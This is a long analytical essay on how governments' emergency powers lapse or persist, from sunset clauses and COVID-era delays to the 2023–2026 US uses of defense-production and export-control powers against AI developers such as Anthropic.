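Formal declarations can also understate the use of emergency powers, because many governments can act without one. India imposed a national lockdown in 2020 by executive decree, and Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees, both without a state of emergency. *This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that governments with strong decree powers were less likely to declare a state of emergency. Among governments that did, the powers they stood to gain explained the decision better than public health conditions did. Any rule that applies only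 to declared emergencies therefore gives governments a reason not to declare one.

### Why terrorism powers lasted and pandemic powers lapsed

In Verfassungsblog's *From the War on Terror to Climate Change* (2022), the legal scholar Alan Greene contrasts the permanent counterterrorism powers that followed 9/11 with COVID-19 powers, which were much more likely to lapse. He gives several reasons for the difference. It is easier to prove that a virus exists, and to predict its spread, than to prove what a secret group is planning. Governments also came to treat terrorism as something to manage rather than defeat, so there is no day when the threat is over. And lockdowns applied to everyone, whereas counterterrorism powers fell mainly on a "suspect community" with little political influence.

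The last reason fits the American record well. Most people hated the restrictions on their own movement, and states lifted them. The Title 42 expulsions, which fell on migrants who could not vote, lasted much longer. Wartime rationing also affected everyone and ended, which is consistent with Greene's argument. But passengers of every kind still take off their belts at airports because of 9/11, so a measure that burdens everyone can last if the burden is small and people think it keeps them safe. Powers that provide benefits can last for the same reason that rent control did. For example, Hungary's new parliament kept its predecessor's caps on fuel prices.

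When American states ended their COVID-19 emergencies also depended heavily on politics, not just on objective facts about the virus. In late February 2022, emergency orders were still active in 25 states, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). They were active in 12 of the 14 states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, but in only 8 of the 23 where Republicans did. An active order did not necessarily mean a lockdown, since an order could remain in force mainly to keep money and staffing rules in place.

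Greene also warns about governments using emergency powers without declaring an emergency. A declaration separates exceptional rules from normal ones, which he calls a "quarantining effect". Governments that locked people down under ordinary health laws, as Britain did, never had that separation. The restrictions ended, but governments could now use the same broad reading of those laws in a less obvious emergency.

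### When an expiry date forces a real decision

The usual remedy is a sunset clause, and constitutions increasingly contain something similar. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that in 1979 fewer than 19% of constitutions both limited the length of an emergency and required legislators to approve any extension, compared with 35.9% in 2017. Most constitutions still lack at least one of these rules, which supports Johnson's claim that constitutions explain how an emergency starts in more detail than how it ends, which Johnson calls the "exit problem".

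Legal scholars who have studied expiry dates in terrorism laws are mostly disappointed by them. John Finn doubted in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) that they produce the careful debate their supporters promise. Emily Berman argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that an expiry date helps an extraordinary power pass by reassuring doubtful legislators, but that when the date arrives, few of them want to be blamed for ending the power just before an attack. An expiry date does no harm if the law would have passed anyway, but if it won the deciding votes, it may have produced the law it was meant to limit. The Patriot Act would probably have passed without expiry dates, given the size of the majorities.

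John Ip's comparison, *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), gives a more mixed picture of sunset clauses, and Canada is the best example in their favor. Its Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 let police arrest people to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions before any charge. Both powers would expire after five years unless both chambers voted to keep them. In February 2007 the House of Commons refused to extend them, by 159 votes to 124. The government had no majority, so it could not rely on party discipline, and police had never used the arrest power or completed a compulsory hearing. Some Liberals voted against the extension, though their party had written the law. In April 2013, days after the Boston Marathon bombing, Parliament voted to restore both powers with a new expiry date.

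Whether legislators cut back emergency powers depends heavily on what they know. Congress cut back Section 215, a US surveillance law, only after the public had learned of the phone records program. Renewal can become routine even without secrecy, as it has for the Defense Production Act.

American states provide broader evidence. About 35 of them put expiry dates on their agencies in the late 1970s, but many later repealed or suspended these laws because the reviews were expensive and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff, which studies each agency before its deadline. Legislators there have abolished about 40 agencies since 1977. Those agencies handled matters such as licensing, and no one feared an attack if they closed. Still, the Texas model addresses one of the main complaints about sunset clauses in terrorism laws, that nobody has properly studied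 the powers before they come up for renewal.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a Senate committee discovered that the United States was still under four declared emergencies, the oldest from the bank closures of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on the old declarations and set rules for new ones. A declaration would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress was to consider every six months whether to end it, and could do so by majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature.

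The Supreme Court removed that last rule as a side effect of a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. The government decided not to deport him, but the House of Representatives overruled the decision with a similar vote. In 1983 the Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without sending the measure to the president, who may veto it. The ruling covered some 200 laws. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985, and since then it has needed either the president's consent or two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency.

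The difference mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245–182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59–41. Under the 1976 rule, those votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress tried again that fall with the same result.

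Congress has ended a national emergency by vote once. Members had been calling for an end to the COVID-19 emergencies since mid-2021, and in January 2023 President Biden announced that they would end on May 11 (Hodge, 2023, *Out Like a Lion*). Congress voted to end one of them sooner, and Biden signed the resolution on April 10, only a month before he had planned to give up the power anyway.

Presidents renew almost every national emergency. About 50 were in force in 2025, including one that President Carter declared in November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis. Most of them support sanctions on foreign countries or people, which a 1977 law lets the president impose only after declaring an emergency. Congress has largely accepted this as a normal tool of foreign policy. But a declaration gives the president powers far beyond sanctions. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government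 by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 legal provisions that a president can use, including powers over communications and transport. She also reports that Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with eleven in all four years of Biden's.

Legislators have weakened the law too. For more than 40 years Congress ignored its duty to consider each emergency every six months. In March 2025 the House majority prevented a vote on ending an emergency that Trump had used for tariffs. It passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days toward the deadline for that vote.

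Several bills since 2019 would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it. A president with a loyal majority could still continue an emergency, but could no longer continue one against the wishes of both chambers. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that reform of emergency powers is urgent.

A binding legislative vote can end emergency powers quickly, as it did in South Korea. The constitution there requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law late on December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Within about three hours, 190 members had entered the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied before dawn. The rule alone might not have been enough. The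 Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also credits the crowds outside, the parliament's staff and some hesitation among the security forces.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve about two months of emergency powers. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. A fairly small minority could eventually end the emergency, so the government would have to keep persuading its opponents that the danger was real.

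No country has adopted the full scheme, but France's emergency after the Paris attacks gives a rough idea of how it might have worked. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and the second by 212 to 31, both enough to meet Ackerman's early thresholds. In May 2016 it approved a third by 46 to 20, just under 70%, so Ackerman's rule would have ended the emergency about two months before the Nice attack, although more members would surely have turned up if the vote had been in doubt. After Nice, the Assembly approved another extension by 489 to 26, which suggests that a frightened and united legislature can meet even a demanding threshold.

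Another weakness is that a government with enough seats to amend the constitution could abolish the rule. After Hungary's 2022 election, Orbán's coalition held about 68% of the seats. It would have needed outside votes at the 70% stage, but it could have abolished the rule without them, because a constitutional amendment required only two-thirds.

South Africa has a milder version of Ackerman's proposal. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60%. During COVID-19 the government never declared a state of emergency. It used a disaster law that let a minister extend the special rules a month at a time without a vote, and the minister kept extending them for two years. Ackerman's critics also object that a minority could end a power the country still needs, or demand favors for its votes, though no real case has tested this.

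### What courts can end

Courts more often rule that a particular law doesn't allow a particular measure than that an emergency is over, and a government may then use another law. In October 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the 1945 statute that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had relied on after the legislature refused to extend her emergency. Within days the state health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a public health law. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 sanctions law does not authorize tariffs. Trump quickly announced new ones under a different law.

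Courts have more effect when they enforce a clear time limit. Wisconsin law allowed a governor's emergency to last 60 days unless the legislature extended it. Governor Tony Evers kept declaring new emergencies for the same pandemic, and in March 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that this was illegal. An executive can get around almost any expiry date by declaring a new emergency unless a court is willing to stop it.

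### New limits on governors

Time limits on governors' emergencies were common before the pandemic. The State Legislative Leaders Foundation's *Who's in Charge Here* explains that many state declarations lapsed after 15, 30 or 60 days unless extended, but in many states the governor could extend them. After COVID-19, 15 states passed laws restricting governors' powers. Those states and Michigan contain about 43% of the US population. Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* describes limits as short as ten days, requirements that legislators approve extensions, and bans on specific measures such as closing businesses or restricting worship.

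Schwab thinks this went too far. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. In Kentucky, a governor responding to a tornado now has 30 days before lawmakers must return and approve an extension. Without a declaration in force, federal aid may stall. Some of these legislatures also have majorities that depend on gerrymandering, whereas a governor has to win the whole state. Schwab prefers rules that call legislators back automatically and let them change individual orders, rather than rules that end the whole response if legislators fail to meet.

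He used to be Pennsylvania's general counsel, so he is defending an office he served, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the effect on emergency response. Pennsylvania offers some early evidence. In May 2021 its voters limited emergencies to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. That August an emergency over opioid deaths, which the governor had renewed every 90 days since January 2018, ended because legislators did not extend it. In June 2023 the governor used an emergency declaration to speed up repairs after a fire destroyed part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the road reopened in 12 days, within the limit. A hurricane or another pandemic would be a harder test. The opioid case suggests that the limit mainly ends emergencies over long-term problems, which ordinary legislation can address.

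### Which features go with powers ending

The features that seem to help often occur together. A country with independent judges usually also has a free press, a strong opposition and leaders who expect to lose elections, so a correlation with any one of them may reflect the others. Peltz found abuse less likely where there was an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate, and well-designed emergency rules, but this was not a randomized experiment, so the same problem applies. Individual cases can show causes more directly. A presidential veto clearly kept the border emergency going in 2019, but there are few similar cases to generalize from.

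| Feature | Evidence | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Most voters bear a heavy cost and notice it | Rationing and lockdowns ended, while terrorism powers and border expulsions lasted longer | Fairly strong across the episodes, but popular benefits and small burdens can last |
| The legislature can end the power without the executive's consent | South Korea in 2024, compared with the US border emergency in 2019 | Strong in these cases, but they are few |
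| The power lapses by default, and legislators know how officials used it | Canada in 2007; Section 215 before and after the leak of 2013 | Moderate; an expiry date alone has a poor record |
| The constitution gives the executive less emergency power | Bjørnskov and Voigt's 850 emergencies | Moderate; a large sample, but a correlation |
| An independent high court and an opposition able to investigate | Peltz's consolidated democracies | Moderate; hard to separate from the general health of a democracy |
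| Each renewal needs a larger majority | South Africa has a partial version, which its government avoided during COVID-19 | Unknown |

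## Is deliberation what makes governments slow?

Limits on emergency powers, such as required votes, could do harm if they delayed a government that had to act within days. But scholars disagree about whether debate is what slows governments down. The first months of COVID-19 are a good test because inquiries have since traced where the delays arose.

### The case for letting the executive lead

Posner and Vermeule defend executive speed by comparing the American responses to 9/11 and to the financial crisis of 2008. They contrast two views of how democracies handle crises. On the "Madisonian" view, named after James Madison, a principal author of the US Constitution, the president needs authorization from Congress after public debate, and may act alone only until Congress can meet. On the "Schmittian" view, named after Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party,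 the executive leads, and legislatures and courts make only minor adjustments to its response. Posner and Vermeule adopt Schmitt's claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis, but leave aside much of his wider theory.

Legislatures act too late for two reasons. Before a crisis, nobody knows who would gain or lose from an emergency law, which should make the law fairer but also leaves no group of legislators with much reason to push for it. Once the crisis starts, a body with hundreds of members, two chambers and many committees can't keep up with events. The executive therefore starts with existing laws, often stretching them, and then asks for new ones.

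Legislators usually agree to the president's plan in a crisis, and Posner and Vermeule think this is rational. In normal times Congress can defeat a proposal by doing nothing, but in a crisis the public demands action. Legislators know less about the threat than officials do, and the president's plan stands out. Anyone who blocks it risks being blamed for the next disaster. Judges have similar reasons to defer, and lawsuits often reach them only after a measure has worked or failed.

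Congress cut back the president's requests in both 2001 and 2008, partly because a president in a hurry has to make concessions, and the House at first rejected the bank rescue. But the president still gained a great deal of power beyond what the law had allowed before each crisis. It is also doubtful that careful deliberation produced the changes Congress made. In the Madisonian account, the Senate restrains hasty legislation, but in 2008 it pressured the House to pass the bank rescue and added favors such as a tax break for makers of wooden arrows.

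Posner and Vermeule name some outcomes that would have proved them wrong, such as Congress refusing the bank rescue or buying the mortgages through its own committees. This test is too generous to their theory because it counts almost any compromise as support. They are probably right that the executive will act first in most crises, but that doesn't mean it will act quickly or well. They also take existing institutions as given, so they don't consider how a better-prepared legislature would perform.

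### Protocols and rehearsals

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist at New York University, argues that rules and speed are compatible. In *In Case of Emergency* (2009), he points out that hospital emergency staff follow strict protocols even when a patient may die within minutes. Nurses check a patient's identity and blood type before a transfusion because people under stress can make deadly mistakes. Holmes argues that legal checks on the executive also help catch mistakes, since officials who must show their evidence to someone else are more likely to discover that their facts are wrong. Without such checks, officials can act on wrong facts, as the Army did when it interned Japanese Americans without hearings.

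The comparison is imperfect because hospitals treat thousands of similar patients and learn which checks are worth the time, while governments face few pandemics or bank panics. A government may follow a protocol written for a different problem.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that deliberating beforehand makes fast action possible. One of her examples is CPR. Researchers have already debated how hard and how fast to press on a patient's chest, so a trained bystander can start at once. Another example is Switzerland, which spent decades building enough bomb shelters for its whole population.

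Scarry had earlier argued that even deliberation during an emergency can be quick. In *Who Defended the Country?* (2003), she compared the US military, which did not stop any of the four planes hijacked on 9/11, with the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93. The passengers learned of the other attacks by phone, took a vote and fought back, all within about half an hour of the hijacking. The comparison is unfair to the military, which had nine minutes' warning of the first plane and less for the others. A few dozen people facing the same death can also agree faster than a legislature. For these reasons, the argument is much weaker than her argument about preparation.

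### Britain's lost month

Britain's prime minister ordered people to stay at home on March 23, 2020. Had he done so a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by July 1, according to modeling in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. That is nearly half of the deaths in the first wave. A week mattered because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week. The estimated reduction in deaths is smaller than that growth rate would suggest, probably because many people were already staying home, partly on official advice issued on March 16. The estimate stops in July, so it doesn't show how many of those people might have died in a later wave.

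Parliament did not cause this delay, because the 1984 public health law let ministers impose the lockdown before any vote. Ministers had already used that law on February 10 to detain travelers who might be infected, and they could have used it to order a lockdown weeks earlier.

The delay happened inside the executive. Britain did too little testing to see how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave the rest of the government misleading assurances. One commentator quoted in The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* blamed "incompetence and over-optimism" at the heart of government for the weeks in which warnings from China were dismissed. It was not clear until March 13 that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in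 a statement on its *Module 2 Report*. Ministers might have avoided a lockdown altogether if they had introduced voluntary measures sooner, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

The emergency bill has a similar history. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) traces the bill to a draft that officials wrote after a 2016 exercise simulating a flu pandemic. On February 5, COBR, the government's crisis committee, decided to develop a bill for the new virus. Two weeks later it assumed that the country would not need the law before the end of March. Hallett points out that this timing roughly fit some forecasts of the epidemic's peak, but that ministers would need to restrict people's movements well before then.

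On March 2, COBR considered using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 instead. That Act lets ministers make emergency rules at once, but the rules lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless it approves them. Even approved rules lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. COBR rejected the idea because there was "still time to legislate" and because the Act requires an urgent need that existing law can't meet. Officials also warned Prime Minister Boris Johnson in a briefing that using such extreme powers "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip".

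Ministers and officials spent about six weeks on the bill, during which they could have consulted people. They planned to give Parliament nine days for it, but then rushed it through in three sitting days over a six-day period. The finished Act did not even contain a lockdown power specific to COVID-19.

### What preparation did for Britain

The 2016 draft did save time. Clara Swinson, a senior health official, told the inquiry that it was key to passing the Act quickly. But the government had never published it or let Parliament examine it, according to the committee of MPs quoted in *MPs say parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid laws*. If Parliament had seen it in 2018, someone might have asked what powers ministers would need for a lockdown. The committee wanted the government to draft a new bill and submit it for scrutiny before the next emergency.

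Britain had also prepared for the wrong disease, flu, which passes from person to person in two or three days, often without symptoms. Tracing infected people's contacts does little to stop flu, so planners had little reason to build a large tracing system, which might have been far more useful against COVID-19.

Plans can also make officials overconfident. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both countries had plenty of plans and still responded badly to COVID-19, which is good evidence against a simple version of Scarry's argument. Hallett recommends planning for several different diseases and testing the plans regularly. That would help, but it can't guarantee that any of the plans will fit the next epidemic.

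More debate in February might not have helped much either. The key facts were already public. On January 24, *The Lancet* had described 41 early patients in Wuhan. About a third needed intensive care, and six died. Parliament therefore had less reason to defer to officials than Congress did after 9/11, when much of the evidence was secret. But the Commons was in recess for part of the month, and hardly any members were calling for a lockdown.

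### America's faulty tests

In the United States, the biggest early failure was in testing. The FDA authorized a test made by the CDC on February 4, 2020, and the CDC sent kits to state laboratories within days. In many of the laboratories, the kits gave positive results for samples containing no virus. CDC scientists later found that one component was contaminated and another had a design flaw. According to an internal review obtained by NPR, the CDC shipped the kits even though a check just before shipping had suggested they could fail about a third of the time. In 2023 the health department's inspector general blamed weak quality controls at the CDC.

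Holmes warns about this kind of mistake. By ignoring a failed check, the CDC saved a few days at most and lost nearly three weeks. The vaccine makers handled haste much better later that year by overlapping the stages of development while keeping the large final trial.

Other laboratories could have filled the gap, but regulations delayed them. In normal times, the FDA generally let hospitals and universities use tests they had developed themselves. On February 4, the health secretary made a formal declaration that allowed the agency to issue emergency authorizations. From then on, a laboratory needed one before it could use its own COVID-19 test, so a procedure meant to speed up new tests made the rules for these laboratories stricter. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, spent about 100 hours on an application and emailed it to the FDA, which told him to mail a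 physical copy as well. On February 29, the agency let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications.

The FDA had reason to be cautious. Its officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel reported in 2020 that 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories had problems with the test's design or the evidence for its accuracy. But in March 2020 the agency let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without review. Many were unreliable, and the FDA tightened its rules in May. Shuren and Stenzel later conceded that the March policy had been flawed.

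South Korea avoided both mistakes because it had changed its rules in advance. After a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, it created a way to authorize new tests quickly in an emergency. On January 27, 2020, when the country had only four known cases, health officials met with about 20 companies and asked them to develop tests. They authorized the first one a week later. By mid-March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people. The United States, with over six times the population, had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea is the best example for Scarry's argument, although its success also depended on officials who remembered the earlier outbreak and acted early.

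Congress was not the main obstacle here. On February 24 the White House requested $2.5 billion in emergency funds. Congress provided $8.3 billion, and President Trump signed the bill on March 6.

| Delay in early 2020 | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| British ministers and officials prepare the emergency bill | 43 days | They assumed that the law could wait until the end of March |
| Parliament passes the bill | 6 days | Legislative procedure |
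| Britain moves from voluntary measures to a lockdown | 7 days | Indecision and poor information |
| American laboratories wait for a reliable CDC test | Nearly 3 weeks | Contamination, a design flaw and weak quality control |
| American laboratories need authorization before using their own tests | 25 days | Regulation |
| Congress approves emergency funds | 11 days | Legislative procedure |

These periods overlap, so they can't be added up. But even if both legislatures had voted instantly, Britain's lockdown and America's first reliable tests probably wouldn't have come any sooner.

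### When to cut debate and when to prepare

Cutting debate saves valuable time when officials know what to do but lack the legal power or money to do it, and the harm grows by the day. All three conditions held when Congress took up the main American relief bill in March 2020. In one week, more than 3 million people filed new unemployment claims, and existing law gave most self-employed workers nothing. Senate leaders introduced their bill on March 19, and Trump signed the final version on March 27. A month of hearings would have left millions of people without money for rent and food.

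Even then, better preparation would have saved several more weeks. Many states did not start paying self-employed workers until late April or May, because they had to set up a new program on old computer systems.

Zachary Fine suggests in the New Statesman that emergency committees of elected representatives could vote instantly, since technology now lets them be reached at any time. Such a committee might have helped pass the relief bill. It would have done little for Britain in February 2020, because ministers already had the power to act and had not decided to use it. Giving the executive more power doesn't make it faster when it is undecided or badly informed.

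Preparation saves more time when officials can foresee the general kind of danger, even if they can't foresee the details. They can publish a draft law, decide which rules to relax, and arrange to collect the data they will need. The main obstacle, which Posner and Vermeule describe, is that legislators have little reason to prepare before a crisis. They often prepare just after one. Congress created emergency authorization for drugs and tests after the anthrax letters, South Korea changed its testing rules after MERS, and Britain wrote a permanent law for failing banks after the run on Northern Rock. But legislators who prepare this way may prepare only for a repeat of the last crisis.

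The UK government has broadly accepted Hallett's recommendations, which include time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on how ministers use them. A parliamentary committee offered a sensible compromise for dangers that no plan fits. It argued that ministers could have used the Civil Contingencies Act as a stopgap in March 2020, acting at once under powers that expire within weeks while Parliament took longer over a law that would last two years.

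## How have emergency-style powers already been used on AI?

The United States has no emergency law made for AI. Since 2023, two presidents have instead applied older laws to AI companies. These laws cover war production, military suppliers and exports. Only a few of the powers they used, all concerning foreigners, required a declared emergency, and Congress did not vote on the new uses beforehand.

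### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied in part on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production. A company had to notify the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At the time, no publicly known model had used that many. The company also had to report the results of its safety tests and explain how it protected the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

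The order used Title VII, the Act's information-gathering power (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). It did not let officials block or change a model, but Republicans still called it overreach. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule and asked for public comment, so a measure that began as a shortcut was moving toward ordinary procedure. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the proposed rule never took effect.

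The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months and ended because the presidency changed hands. The government published too little about the reports for outsiders to judge whether they were useful.

### The Pentagon's three-day deadline

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

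On February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to back down. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The government did not dispute this account of the meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had three days to respond, while Hegseth's January order had allowed the department 180 days to change the contracts.

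The Pentagon would have needed Title I of the Act to force a sale, and Title I is far more coercive than the reporting power Biden used. The government regularly uses Title I to put its orders ahead of other customers', but it has barely used Title I's power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legality of forcing a sale depends on whether Claude without restrictions is an existing product on new terms or a new product. The government could argue that the model would stay the same, and Anthropic could reply that its usage rules are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government on this point, but an order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's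 behavior.

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26 despite the threat, and the Pentagon never invoked the Act. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two courts on the same label

Hegseth imposed the supply chain label under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions at issue. Lin also found that they had shown no urgency that would justify acting before Anthropic could respond. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company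 as essential a few days before he called it a danger to national security.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns a 2018 law that normally requires the department to notify a supplier and hear its answer before acting. The secretary can delay this if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront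 enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

Hegseth's two threats are more compatible than Lin suggests, because a supplier can be both valuable and unreliable. But doubts about Claude's reliability in combat do not justify making a contractor stop using it for unrelated civilian work.

Lin's ruling concerned the other law, so it remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing. A rehearing could clarify when officials may call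 a matter urgent and skip the usual steps. The appeals judges listed this among the case's "novel and difficult questions" in an April order, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces.

### Eighteen days offline

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design the classified tests. The order stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

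A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for the general public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The department gave it roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. As Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

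Commerce avoided public rulemaking by using an "is informed" letter. Its export regulations already require licenses for certain dangerous uses of American technology. They also let the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that a particular transaction falls under those rules. The bureau can therefore apply a public rule to one company privately and immediately. Nobody outside gets to comment on a draft, and other companies may never see the letter.

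The bureau had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022, then published general rules on AI chips that October. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers or countries, whereas the June letter covered every foreign national in the world.

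The decision also got less review inside the government than an ordinary license application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. A partner that both the government and Anthropic trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards, which Sacks said could give users a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation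 of the risk. If Sacks and Kessler are right, a public rulemaking would have left the weakness open to foreign attackers for months.

Anthropic said the tester had found only a narrow way past the safeguards and had used it to find a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about those flaws and other companies' public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". If the company is right, the same capability was still available from other developers after the government's letter took away Anthropic's models.

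Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the government's assessment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had tested other models against the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had bypassed the interagency review and public notice that the export law requires for emerging technologies.

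Commerce's legal case was uncertain as well. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied it to people from everywhere. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but not the weights, and the bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on June 23, and Commerce dropped the requirement a week later, which left a court little time to decide.

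Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the disputed technique more than 99% of the time, and the department's testing center had called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

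### How export controls outlived their emergency

The law behind the June letter has its own history as an emergency measure. Congress first gave the president broad control over exports of military value in 1940, and after the war it kept replacing or renewing the power, usually with an expiry date. In August 1994 the law then in force lapsed because Congress had not agreed on a new one. President Clinton declared a national emergency and kept the same regulations in force under the 1977 sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress revived the old law in late 2000, but it lapsed again in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared another emergency, citing the lapse as part of the reason.

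American export controls therefore rested on declared emergencies for about 23 of the 24 years before August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defense bill. The Act has no end date. It was an improvement in one respect, because a power the country used every day now rested on a proper statute instead of the implausible claim that a gap in the law had been a crisis for two decades.

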